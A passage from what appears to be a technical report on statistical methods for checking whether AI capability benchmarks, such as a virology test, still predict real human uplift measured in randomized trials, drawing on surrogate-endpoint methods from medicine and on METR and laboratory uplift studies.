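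Between-generation scatter is the variation that would remain however many people took part. For instance, two models with the same score may differ in how clearly they explain a step to a novice. The squared residuals for A to D add up to 0.20. Fitting a slope and an intercept to four points leaves two degrees of freedom, so the evaluators divide 0.20 by 2 and get 0.10. Subtracting the 0.06 due to sampling noise leaves 0.04 for between-generation scatter.

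The last source is uncertainty in the line, because four other studies would have given a different slope and intercept. The complete calculation is:

standardized residual = (measured uplift - predicted uplift) / √(S + B + L)

S is the sampling variance of the new study, B is the between-generation variance and L is the variance of the line at the new model's score. If all the studies are equally precise, then:

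L = (S + B) × [1/k + (x - m)² / Q]

Here k is the number of past anchor studies, x is the new model's logit, m is the mean of the past logits, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from m. If the studies differed greatly in size, the evaluators would give the more precise ones more weight and adjust the formula.

In the example, m is -0.2 and Q is 0.8. Generation E is 1.0 above the mean, so the bracket is 1/4 + 1/0.8 = 1.5 and L is 0.15. The three variances add up to 0.25, so the standardized residual is 0.6/√0.25 = 1.2. An evaluator who counted only sampling noise would have got 2.4 and might have raised an alarm. Including between-generation scatter but treating the line as exact would have given 1.9.

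If the evaluators knew all the variances exactly, 95% of standardized residuals would fall between -1.96 and +1.96 without drift. But they have estimated the scatter from four residuals, with two degrees of freedom. If those residuals are small by chance, the denominator will be too small and the new standardized residual too large. Student's t distribution allows for this by widening the limits. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% multiplier is 4.30.

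| Past anchor studies | Degrees of freedom | 95% multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.31 |
| 30 | 28 | 2.05 |

For generation E, the 95% prediction range is therefore 1.0 ± 4.30 × 0.5, or -1.15 to 3.15, which corresponds to odds ratios of 0.3 to 23. Any result in this range, from a serious handicap to a huge uplift, would be compatible with no drift. The range is wide mostly because there are so few past studies, and collecting ten would take five years at two anchor studies a year.

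Using several benchmarks, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, makes the shortage worse because each benchmark adds another coefficient to estimate. With an intercept and three benchmarks, the regression would pass exactly through all four anchor results and leave no information about scatter.

### Why the line needs whole studies

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, using surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of outcomes that take years to observe, such as survival. Under the strict standard set in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice's central criterion is that, once a patient's surrogate result is known, the treatment the patient received gives no further information about the outcome.

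Researchers can examine that criterion within a single trial by following individual patients, but this is not enough to validate a surrogate, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains. In 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those who had a complete response, meaning no invasive tumour was left after drug treatment before surgery, had less than half the rate of later events, such as recurrence or death, of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a treatment's effect on the complete response rate explained only about 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on those later events.

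One reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whichever drug they take. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who did not respond, which narrows the gap later. A drug can also affect survival by a route that doesn't involve the surrogate.

Uplift studies are open to the same mistake. If participants who answer more of the proxy's questions correctly with a model's help also do better in the laboratory, that is poor evidence that a higher-scoring model will give more uplift, because skilled people would probably do better at both with any model. A developer who sees a high proxy score and adds safeguards is like the doctors changing the treatment. If the anchor study then uses the safeguarded model, it will find less uplift and make a good proxy look like a poor predictor.

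Evaluators need trial-level surrogacy, which means that effects on the proxy predict effects on the true outcome across trials. For a capability proxy, the comparison must span model generations, so a trial with 153 participants adds one point to the calibration line.

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, showed how to predict from a proxy and measure the error, using 24 treatment comparisons from 15 HIV trials. Their proxy was a drug's effect on CD4 immune cell count after six months, and their outcome was its effect on AIDS or death over two years. They fitted a line through the pairs of effects, allowing for noise in both and for scatter between trials. Then they left out each comparison in turn, predicted it from the rest, and divided the prediction error by its standard deviation. All 24 standardized errors lay between -1.6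 and +1.5, which they took as a good fit.

The standardized residual for a proxy is almost the same calculation, except that an evaluator monitoring drift can use only earlier studies to make the prediction. Daniels and Hughes also include the noise in the new surrogate measurement, multiplied by the square of the slope. For a 322-question proxy in the invented example, this term would add less than 0.004 to a total variance of 0.25, so omitting it makes little difference.

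Even 24 comparisons were too few to estimate the scatter between trials precisely. When the CD4 difference was zero, the 95% prediction interval for the log hazard ratio was ±0.12 under one starting assumption about the scatter and ±0.22 under another. With only four anchor studies, the interval would depend far more on that assumption.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, had data from only four ovarian cancer trials. They judged this too few for their method, so they divided the two largest trials by hospital and obtained 50 units. Evaluators can't do the same by splitting an uplift study between laboratories. Each hospital had its own estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate, but a model's proxy score is the same in every laboratory. The extra points would all have the same proxy score,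 so they couldn't show how uplift changes with the score.

A case from medicine also looks very much like proxy drift. In advanced colorectal cancer, time to disease progression was once an excellent surrogate for survival. Across 10 trials, treatment effects on progression explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%, and the confidence intervals of the two estimates do not overlap. Buyse and colleagues (2022) point to the growing number of effective treatments available after progression as an explanation. The measurement stayed the same while care changed, much as new tools can change what people achieve with a model without affecting its proxy score.

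### Surrogacy in AI evaluation

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to commercial AI products. For example, a company that changes a customer-support agent's prompt and sees the agent's score rise on an offline test might want to know whether it can release the change without first running an experiment on users. The paper treats each change as one trial, with an effect on the test score and an effect on what users experience.

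It proves that trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's criterion are logically independent, using two constructed cases. In the first, each change raises the score by either 1 or 2 units, and a coin toss determines whether it improves or worsens the user outcome by 1. Within any single change, the score accounts for the whole effect on users, so Prentice's criterion holds. But the relationship between score and outcome is positive for some changes and negative for others, so the size of a score gain does not predict whether users benefited. In the second case, each change affects the score and the user outcome equally, so its effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on users. But individual scores are so noisy that knowing whether a user received the change still helps predict that user's outcome, so Prentice's criterion fails.

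Most checks on AI tests are weaker than either kind of surrogacy. Schultzberg notes that developers typically check whether an automated grader agrees with human experts about individual answers, or whether a test ranks models as people would. A virology test could pass both checks and still fail to predict how much the next model will help a novice.

Precise measurement does not solve this problem. Schultzberg analysed 183 experiments in which a news site had tested alternative headlines on its readers. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the click rate. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction for noise, the change in rating explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. Under the resulting rule, a headline could have been released untested only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale. Clarity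 was probably the wrong thing to measure, since a vague headline can attract clicks.

The paper's standardized residual has the same form as the one for uplift but leaves out uncertainty in the fitted line, because it treats the line as known. This assumption is easier to defend with the 200 past changes in the paper's main example than with four anchor studies. Schultzberg also warns that mixing different kinds of change can create a correlation that none of them has alone. He uses simulated audits to catch a relationship that breaks after release.

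### How noise hides a good proxy

Measurement noise makes a proxy look worse than it is, an effect called attenuation. Schultzberg gives an example in which the true squared correlation between test effects and user effects is 0.6, so one explains 60% of the variation in the other. The true test effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so 0.8 of the observed variation is real. The true user effects have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so 0.5 of the observed variation is real. The observed squared correlation is therefore, on average over many changes, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

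Correcting for noise could decide whether evaluators keep a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safe stand-in task should explain at least about 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks before researchers use it to draw conclusions about more distant ones. A proxy as good as the one in Schultzberg's example would fall just short of that threshold unless researchers made the correction.

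The correction subtracts the known noise variance from each observed variance and recalculates the correlation. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 changes, a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. The correction is much less reliable with four points. For generations A to D, the uncorrected squared correlation is 0.5, and correcting for sampling noise in the uplift results raises it to 0.91. If the sampling variance were 0.07 instead of 0.06, the corrected value would be 1.05, above the maximum possible value of 1. An evaluator with so few anchors should report both figures and place little trust in either.

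Noise in the uplift results scatters the points around the line without systematically tilting it, but noise in the proxy scores flattens the line. If only 80% of the variation in scores is real, a true slope of 0.5 will appear on average as 0.4. The prediction will then be about 0.1 too low for a model like generation E, whose score is 1.0 above the mean on the logit scale, 0.14 too low for a model 1.4 above the mean, and 0.18 too low for one 1.8 above. A series of stronger models would therefore produce growing positive residuals even if the proxy had not drifted. Evaluators can reduce the noise in proxy scores with little extra work by running the proxy several times with reworded questions, since Kearns describes studies in which paraphrasing alone shifted scores considerably.

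### Predicting beyond past scores

A fitted line is most reliable near the middle of the data, but evaluators need it for the newest and strongest model, which usually scores higher than any model used to fit it. The formula for L quantifies this problem. In the invented example, the full prediction error would be 0.35 for a model at the average of the past logits. It is 0.5 for generation E and would be 0.61 for the next model, at a logit of 1.2.

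Those figures depend on the line staying straight, and four past results between 31% and 60% can't show what happens at 69%. A novice attempting a long procedure might gain little from a model that makes one serious mistake in every session, but a great deal from one that makes none. Uplift could then rise sharply over a small range of proxy scores. It could instead level off if the remaining obstacle is manual skill, which a better model may do little to improve. Schultzberg acknowledges that such a threshold or ceiling would break the linear model.

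Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that past and future changes come from the same population. Successive model generations violate it because developers build each one to surpass the last. In the context of drug trials, Buyse and colleagues called the step from familiar treatments to a new one a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biological reasoning. For an AI model, the corresponding evidence would concern why it helps people, such as records of which model mistakes stopped earlier participants and tests of whether the new model still makes them.

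An error in the line also affects every later prediction made from it. If the slope fitted to A to D is too low, generation E and every stronger model after it will tend to show positive residuals. In the invented example, the residuals for E and its successor would have a correlation of 0.66 even without drift, so two high values in a row are much weaker evidence of drift than two independent ones. Refitting the line after each study removes this correlation if the relationship is stable, but it also builds any real shift into the line. Occasionally including an older or weaker model in an anchor study would help more, because it adds a result near the middle of the line.

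Saturation creates a different problem. The Virology Capabilities Test scores of Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 convert to logits of 0.20, 0.32 and 0.36. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of those that could have been on the test, each logit has a standard error of about 0.11. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise than this suggests because all three answered the same questions, but their order is still uncertain. When a stronger model scores the same as its predecessor, the calibration line predicts the same uplift for both. The formula also gives a modest prediction error, because the new score is close to old ones, even though the new model may be far more capable. The evaluators then have no usable proxy score for that model, and a harder proxy would need its own calibration line.

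### An eight-study example

Methods for detecting drift use a sequence of standardized residuals. The following invented sequence covers eight anchor studies six months apart, all run after the studies used to fit the line. From the fifth study onwards, the true relationship is one standard deviation higher.

| Study | Months since first | Chance error | True shift | Standardized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
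| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 6 | -0.6 | 0 | -0.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 18 | -0.2 | 0 | -0.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 30 | -0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 42 | -0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

An evaluator would see only the last column. The sequence is deliberately easy for the evaluator, who is assumed to know the line and the amount of scatter already, and the chance errors are assumed to be independent. With the sampling noise and between-generation scatter used for generation E, one standard deviation would be a log odds ratio of 0.32. The shift would then multiply the odds ratio by about 1.4, so a model predicted to double people's odds of success would actually raise them 2.7-fold.

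The residuals average about zero before the change and 1.1 after it. The largest, 1.6 in the seventh study, is still below 1.96, so an evaluator who judged each study separately by that limit would raise no alarm in three and a half years.

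## Telling proxy drift from changes in the study itself

The eight-study example assumes that every rerun measures uplift in the same way. Real reruns happen months apart, with new participants and sometimes new graders, so a residual can change even when the proxy works as well as before. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had worked on uplift studies. One warned that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models.

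A change in the study that raises measured uplift makes the residual more positive, which can make a working proxy appear to be failing. A change that lowers measured uplift is more dangerous because it can cancel a real increase in uplift and leave the residual near zero.

### Practice, training and tools

Practice with AI raises the residual. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably gain little from a model but might succeed after six months of learning to use one.

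Training during the study has the same effect. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course on language models before assigning them to groups. They suspect that using the models well takes more skill than the course provided, and suggest stronger training in future. A rerun with stronger training could show more uplift with the same models, as could one that added better tools, such as the specialised biology systems that have appeared since the trial.

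The argument that practice with models matters is stronger than the evidence for it. In the laboratory trial, heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and prior experience with models did not significantly change the uplift. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### The control group's internet

Uplift also falls when the control group improves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that people use AI to write online content. Control participants can therefore get a model's help without opening a chatbot, and some may use a chatbot at home after hours, both of which lower the residual.

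The effect can be large. Suppose half the people with a model succeed in each of two studies, but AI-written search results raise the control group's success rate from 20% in the first to 30% in the second. The log odds ratio falls from 1.39 to 0.85, although people with the model did as well as before. That drop of 0.54 would cancel most of the +0.6 residual in the earlier example.

Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the study's devices and network. In exit surveys, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Some specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

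Evaluators can also hold the control group's resources fixed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the example of Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources". This makes reruns easier to compare, but each year the control group looks less like real novices, who have newer resources. Whichever control they choose, evaluators should publish both groups' success rates, because uplift can shrink while both groups become more capable.

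### METR's developer trial

The clearest example of a rerun going wrong comes from software development. METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). It began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result.

METR's second trial included 10 developers from the first and 47 new recruits from a wider range of projects (METR, 2026). The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The data cover more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

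Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82 among returning developers, a drop of 31%. Among new recruits it was 0.96, 19% below the original 1.19. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the groups may be chance, but an evaluator's estimate of how much the tools had improved would depend heavily on which group they used.

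Selection was a more serious problem. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of those five from the study, the measured saving on the remaining six is only 8%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, reports that METR's analysis adjusted for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. Such an adjustment cannot account for tasks that developers never submitted.

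The trial had other faults, which METR considered less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. The lower pay probably also discouraged people from taking part, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more.

METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that the data are only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable". The bias is worrying for an evaluator monitoring a proxy because it grows as models improve. As AI becomes more useful, more people refuse to work without it, so the study misses more of the uplift.

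Participants in a laboratory trial cannot withhold tasks that the researchers assign, but they can decline to join, or leave after being assigned to the control group. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment and counted dropouts as failures. If frustrated control participants left, counting them as failures would make uplift look larger, the opposite of METR's problem. There was no sign of this in 2025, when similar numbers dropped out or missed too many sessions in the control group (12) and the model group (13).

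METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which could persuade more developers to accept working without AI, and fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit. It is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would also make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but it would make recruitment harder and the results less precise.

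### Graders and success thresholds

New graders can raise or lower the residual. If they do not know which group produced each submission, stricter or more lenient marking affects both groups, but it can still change the uplift. If more lenient graders had added 0.1 to every score in Anthropic's virology protocol trial, the difference between the Opus 4.6 group (0.52) and the control group (0.27) would have stayed the same, but the ratio would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.7. Graders who know that a submission came from a newer model may expect it to be better and score it higher.

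Success thresholds can change during a study. Hong and colleagues amended three criteria. On the second day, they added an easier milestone to a preliminary test because few people were passing. They cut a yield requirement in the cloning task to a fifth of its original level before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, but before they knew who had used the models, they cut the output required for virus production to a fifth.

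The researchers could not have chosen these amendments to favour one group, given when they made them, but a rerun using the original criteria would be a harder test. Log odds ratios are less sensitive to such changes than percentage-point differences, provided the model multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every threshold.

### Refusals and new models during a study

Refusals lower the residual if the new study used models with safeguards and the earlier ones did not. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information despite safeguards, so refusals probably had a small effect there, though stricter safeguards could have a larger one.

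Safeguards can also change without notice. A specialist working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model had begun to refuse far more often, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. An evaluator who missed such an update might blame the proxy for the drop in uplift.

New models introduced during a study can also bias the residual, in a direction that depends on which model's proxy score the evaluator uses. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. If participants used both old and new models, the old model's score would make the prediction too low and the residual too high, while the new model's score would do the reverse. With the calibration line from the earlier example, a difference of 0.4 between the models' scores on the logit scale changes the predicted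 log odds ratio by 0.2.

Researchers can fix the model version for the whole study, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. If they let participants switch models, they can weight each model's proxy score by how much participants used it. Hong and colleagues recorded how much text each participant generated with each developer's models, which would allow at least a rough weighting.

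### Testing an old model again

A repeated-model arm is a group in the new study that uses a model from the previous one. Since that model has not changed, any change in its measured uplift must come from the study or from chance.

Suppose the study of generation E in the earlier example had included a group using generation D. The previous study found a log odds ratio of 0.9 for D, and the new one finds 1.3. The calculation is:

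study change = 1.3 - 0.9 = +0.4

adjusted residual for E = (1.6 - 0.4) - 1.0 = +0.2

The extra group lets the evaluator attribute 0.4 of the +0.6 residual to changes in the study and 0.2 to the new model. Without it, the evaluator might attribute the entire residual to the proxy.

The subtraction can also reveal drift that the unadjusted residual misses. Suppose instead that AI-written search results had helped the control group, so that D's log odds ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and that E's matched the predicted 1.0. The unadjusted residual would be zero. Subtracting D's change of −0.4 would give an adjusted residual of +0.4, because the control group's improvement had lowered E's log odds ratio too.

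*Cyborg evals* similarly proposes comparing people using current models with people using the next generation on software tasks, because developers have become so used to AI that their performance is no longer comparable with that of earlier years. A repeated-model arm provides this comparison. E's adjusted uplift is D's old result plus the difference between E and D in the new study (0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2), so the calculation does not use the new control group. An evaluator who could not recruit people willing to work without AI could still calculate the adjusted residual, but not how much uplift either model gives under current conditions.

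The method assumes that changes in the study affect both models equally on the log-odds scale, which may not be true. Experienced users might get much more out of a strong model than a weak one, in which case D's improvement would understate the effect of practice on E. Safeguards on only one model would also distort the comparison.

### The price of the subtraction

The adjustment increases sampling error. In the earlier example, comparing a model group with a control group gave a sampling variance of 0.06, with 0.03 from each group. Comparing E with D in the new study also gives 0.06, and D's old result adds another 0.06. The adjusted uplift therefore has a variance of 0.12, twice that of the unadjusted figure. If D and E had separate control groups, the variance would be 0.18.

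If the evaluator knows the calibration line exactly, between-generation scatter adds 0.04 to the variance in either case. The total variance rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.40, so the adjusted residual of +0.2 is only half a standard deviation. The estimated study change of +0.4 has a standard error of 0.35, so the evaluator also could not be confident that the study had changed at all.

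By this calculation, the subtraction removes more error than it adds only when changes between studies typically exceed 0.24, the square root of the added variance. A change of that size multiplies the odds ratio by about 1.3.

The calculation changes when the line is fitted to only a few studies, because D's old result then affects both the prediction and the correction, and some of its error cancels. With the line fitted to generations A to D, this error happens to cancel completely, and the full prediction variance falls from 0.25 to 0.19. Evaluators should therefore calculate the variance of the whole expression instead of adding the variances of its parts as though they were independent.

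The extra group also needs about 133 more participants to reach this precision. All the groups can share the laboratory, tasks and grading system, though, and METR notes in its essay on the laboratory trial that most of the costs were fixed.

### Fixed tasks and blind regrading

A repeated-model arm measures the combined effect of all the changes in a study but cannot identify which change was responsible. Keeping the tasks, time limits and rubric the same removes some possible causes. Based on the details the Future of Life Institute lists, a close repeat of Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial of Claude 4 would also need participants from the same two contractors and graders from Deloitte.

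Even with the same rubric, graders can become stricter or more lenient. To check for this, evaluators can mix old submissions with new ones, remove dates and model names, and have the same graders mark them all. If submissions that originally averaged 0.60 now average 0.55, grading has become stricter. The evaluators should regrade work from both the model and control groups and recalculate the old uplift, because a change in grading may affect good and bad submissions differently. Hong and colleagues took a similar precaution in their trial by mixing laboratory samples from both groups before assessment.

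Regrading works best for written plans and protocols, because laboratory samples may not survive until the next study. Evaluators who keep the original measurements can still apply a new threshold to old laboratory results. Blinding may also be imperfect, since graders can tell that a submission is old if it mentions an outdated product.

Fixed tasks have a weakness too, because they don't capture how people change their mix of work when they use AI. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) considers an engineer who spends equal time on documents and code, and whose coding speed doubles with AI. Productivity rises by 33% on the original mix of work. The engineer then shifts towards coding, and the gain on the new mix is 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the work lies between the two. In a second example, where coding becomes five times faster, the gain is 67%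 on the original mix and 200% on the new one.

An old set of tasks will probably understate uplift more over time, because attackers can choose the methods for which AI helps most. Solutions to old tasks may also appear online, where the control group can find them. Both effects lower the residual. But if each study used a completely new set of tasks, it would be impossible to tell whether a rise in measured uplift came from a better model or an easier test.

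A compromise is to keep a fixed core of tasks and replace the rest gradually. Evaluators would calculate residuals from the core and check whether uplift was growing faster on the other tasks than on the core. Using each new task in at least two studies would help them separate its difficulty from changes in the models. Specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest that organisations build shared task libraries, which would spread the cost.

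### Missing models and better users

The old model may no longer be available, because developers withdraw models and outside evaluators usually cannot keep copies. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to fixed versions, through a secure research environment if necessary. An open-weight model is a more reliable long-term reference because anyone can store its files, though it may be weaker than the models that raise the most concern.

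If no model stays available for long, each study can retest a model from the previous study, but error accumulates along the chain. With groups of the size in the example, each link adds 0.06 to the variance, so after four reruns the adjusted uplift has a variance of 0.30. Comparing the newest model directly with one from the first study would keep the variance at 0.12. However, a permanent reference model eventually falls so far behind new models that changes in the study may no longer affect both equally.

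A deeper objection to the repeated-model arm is that people may have learned to use the old model better. Analysts would then subtract the added uplift as a change in the study, although it is real and available to attackers too. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they would do after a few more years of practice.

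Evaluators should therefore report both residuals. In the example, the unadjusted +0.6 is the better guide to present danger, provided the tasks, grading and control group have stayed the same. The adjusted +0.2 better indicates whether the proxy misestimates the new model's uplift relative to the old one's. If D's uplift rose because users had become more skilled, the calibration line is out of date for every model they can still use, including models already released.

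## How small a drift can be detected with few participants and few model generations

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest lasting change that a comparison of anchor studies would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on both the number of participants in each study and the number of model generations studied, and having many of one does not make up for having few of the other.

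### Participants and generations

Suppose evaluators run k anchor studies, each on a new model generation, with n people in each group. If about half the participants succeed and the evaluators know the calibration line exactly, then:

variance of the average residual = (B + 8/n) / k

B is the between-generation variance, and 8/n is the sampling variance of one study (4/n from each group). Recruiting more participants reduces only the sampling variance. With unlimited participants, the variance would still be B/k, which only more generations can reduce.

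To look for drift, evaluators subtract the average residual before a suspected change from the average after it. With k studies on each side, the difference has twice the variance above. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true drift is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power. The table uses this rule and the invented between-generation variance of 0.04 from earlier. Each entry is the factor by which the odds ratio must differ from its predicted value for the test to have 80% power.

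| Studies before and after | 77 per group | 133 per group | 1,000 per group | Unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 and 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 and 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Eight studies with 77 people per group would need 1,232 participants in total and could detect a change as small as 2.1-fold, whereas two studies with 1,000 per group would need 4,000 participants and could detect only changes of 2.4-fold or more. At 200 people per group, the variance from sampling participants equals the variance from this much scatter, and beyond that point adding participants improves detection less and less.

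Nobody has measured how much uplift results scatter between model generations, so the smallest detectable drift could actually be much larger. If the standard deviation of that scatter were 0.4 instead of 0.2, two studies could not detect a change smaller than 4.9-fold, even with unlimited participants.

### How the laboratory trial lost its power

The formula assumes that half the participants succeed, but in the laboratory trial hardly anyone completed the core workflow, which the researchers had not expected.

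Hong and colleagues chose their sample size from pilot simulations in which the control group's success rates were 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production. Allowing for some correlation between tasks, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete all three. Detecting that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test required about 75 people per group, and the trial enrolled 76 and 77.

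The cell culture estimate was nearly right, since 55% of the control group succeeded. But only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, so very few completed the whole workflow. The study was planned to have 90% power to detect a difference equivalent to an odds ratio of 2.9. At the control group's actual completion rate, power was only 73% for an odds ratio of 3 and 36% for an odds ratio of 2. Because so few people succeeded, the researchers also had to replace their registered test, which relies on a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test. They made the switch before they knew who had used the models.

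Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, though less so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute, none of whom knew the results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Source of the estimate | Control group | Model group | Participants needed per group |
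|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 115 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 280 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 385 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |

The last column applies the trial's original test and its 90% power target to each pair of rates. If the superforecasters had been right, the trial would have had about 45% power at its actual size. The trial team could have learned this from earlier forecasts, but it contacted the institute only in August 2025, the month the trial ended. For a rerun, evaluators could collect forecasts before fixing the sample size and also use the first trial's control group as a guide.

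The survey also suggests how much change a rerun might have to detect. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat (medians). Those forecasts may be too low, because 2026 models no longer make several mistakes that held participants back. But if 11% is right and the control group's success rate stays the same, a 2030 repeat of the same size would have only about a 14% chance of showing a significant change in uplift.

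### Comparing two laboratory trials

The standard errors calculated earlier from the trial's counts were 0.69 for the log odds ratio of the core workflow and 0.34 for that of cell culture. We can use them to estimate how large a change must be for two such trials to detect it.

If a second trial were equally precise, the standard error of the difference would be 1.41 times as large, or 0.98 for the core workflow and 0.48 for cell culture. Multiplying by 2.8 and converting back from logarithms gives a minimum detectable change of about 15-fold for the core workflow and 3.8-fold for cell culture. A 15-fold change would mean that the share of model users completing the workflow rose from 5% to about 46% while the control group's share stayed the same. Adding the invented between-generation scatter raises the minimum detectable changes to about 17-fold and 4.7-fold.

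A bigger second trial would help only to a limited extent, because it can't reduce the noise in the first trial's results. Even with unlimited participants in the second trial, the smallest detectable change would be 6.9-fold for the core workflow and 2.6-fold for cell culture.

These figures are rough because the normal approximation behind them is poor when only four or five people in each group succeed. An exact test avoids the approximation by counting all the ways the successes could have been divided between the groups. Suppose five control participants succeed again in the second trial. Under the normal approximation, the change in uplift is significant if at least 18 of the 77 model users succeed. Under the exact test, with 2.5% in each tail, at least 23 must succeed. The exact test could not detect a fall at all, because even if no model user succeeded in the second trial, the one-sided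 probability of that result without any change would be 13%.

The approximation also assumes that the second trial is as noisy as the first. If many more people completed the workflow, the second trial would be more precise, and accounting for this lowers the 15-fold figure to about 11-fold. In cell culture, the same correction raises the 3.8-fold figure for an increase in uplift to about 5-fold, because about 92% of model users would then be succeeding and the small number of failures would limit the trial's precision.

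Changes that experts consider important could therefore go unnoticed. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the control group completed the workflow. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Even on the normal approximation, comparing such a repeat with the 2025 trial would have only 64% power to detect the change.

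Showing that a new model gives uplift is much easier than showing that it gives more uplift than the last one. In its essay on the trial, METR (2026) uses 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future study might find. If the control group again succeeded 6.6% of the time, the second trial would have about 71% power to detect that uplift, but only about 45% power to detect that uplift had increased since 2025.

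Statisticians call a change in uplift between model generations an interaction, because the effect of model access depends on the generation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect. Measuring the change requires two trials, each twice as large as a single trial to detect the uplift. The factor of four applies when the change is as large as the uplift, and it rises to about 16 when the change is half that size.

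The same guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, to guard against false positives. At 80% power, this threshold requires 70% more participants than the usual 0.05. Raising power from 80% to the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, while keeping the 0.05 threshold, requires almost the same increase (66%). An evaluator who can recruit enough participants for only one of these changes should choose the higher power, because missing a real increase in uplift is more dangerous than reporting a false one.

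### Four studies before a change and four after

The calculations so far treat the residual standard deviation as known. In practice, evaluators must estimate it from the same few residuals, which weakens the test. With four anchor studies before a known date and four after it, a t-test reaches 80% power only when the shift is at least about 2.4 residual standard deviations, compared with 2.0 if the standard deviation were known.

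| Studies before and after | Detectable shift in residual standard deviations |
|---|---|
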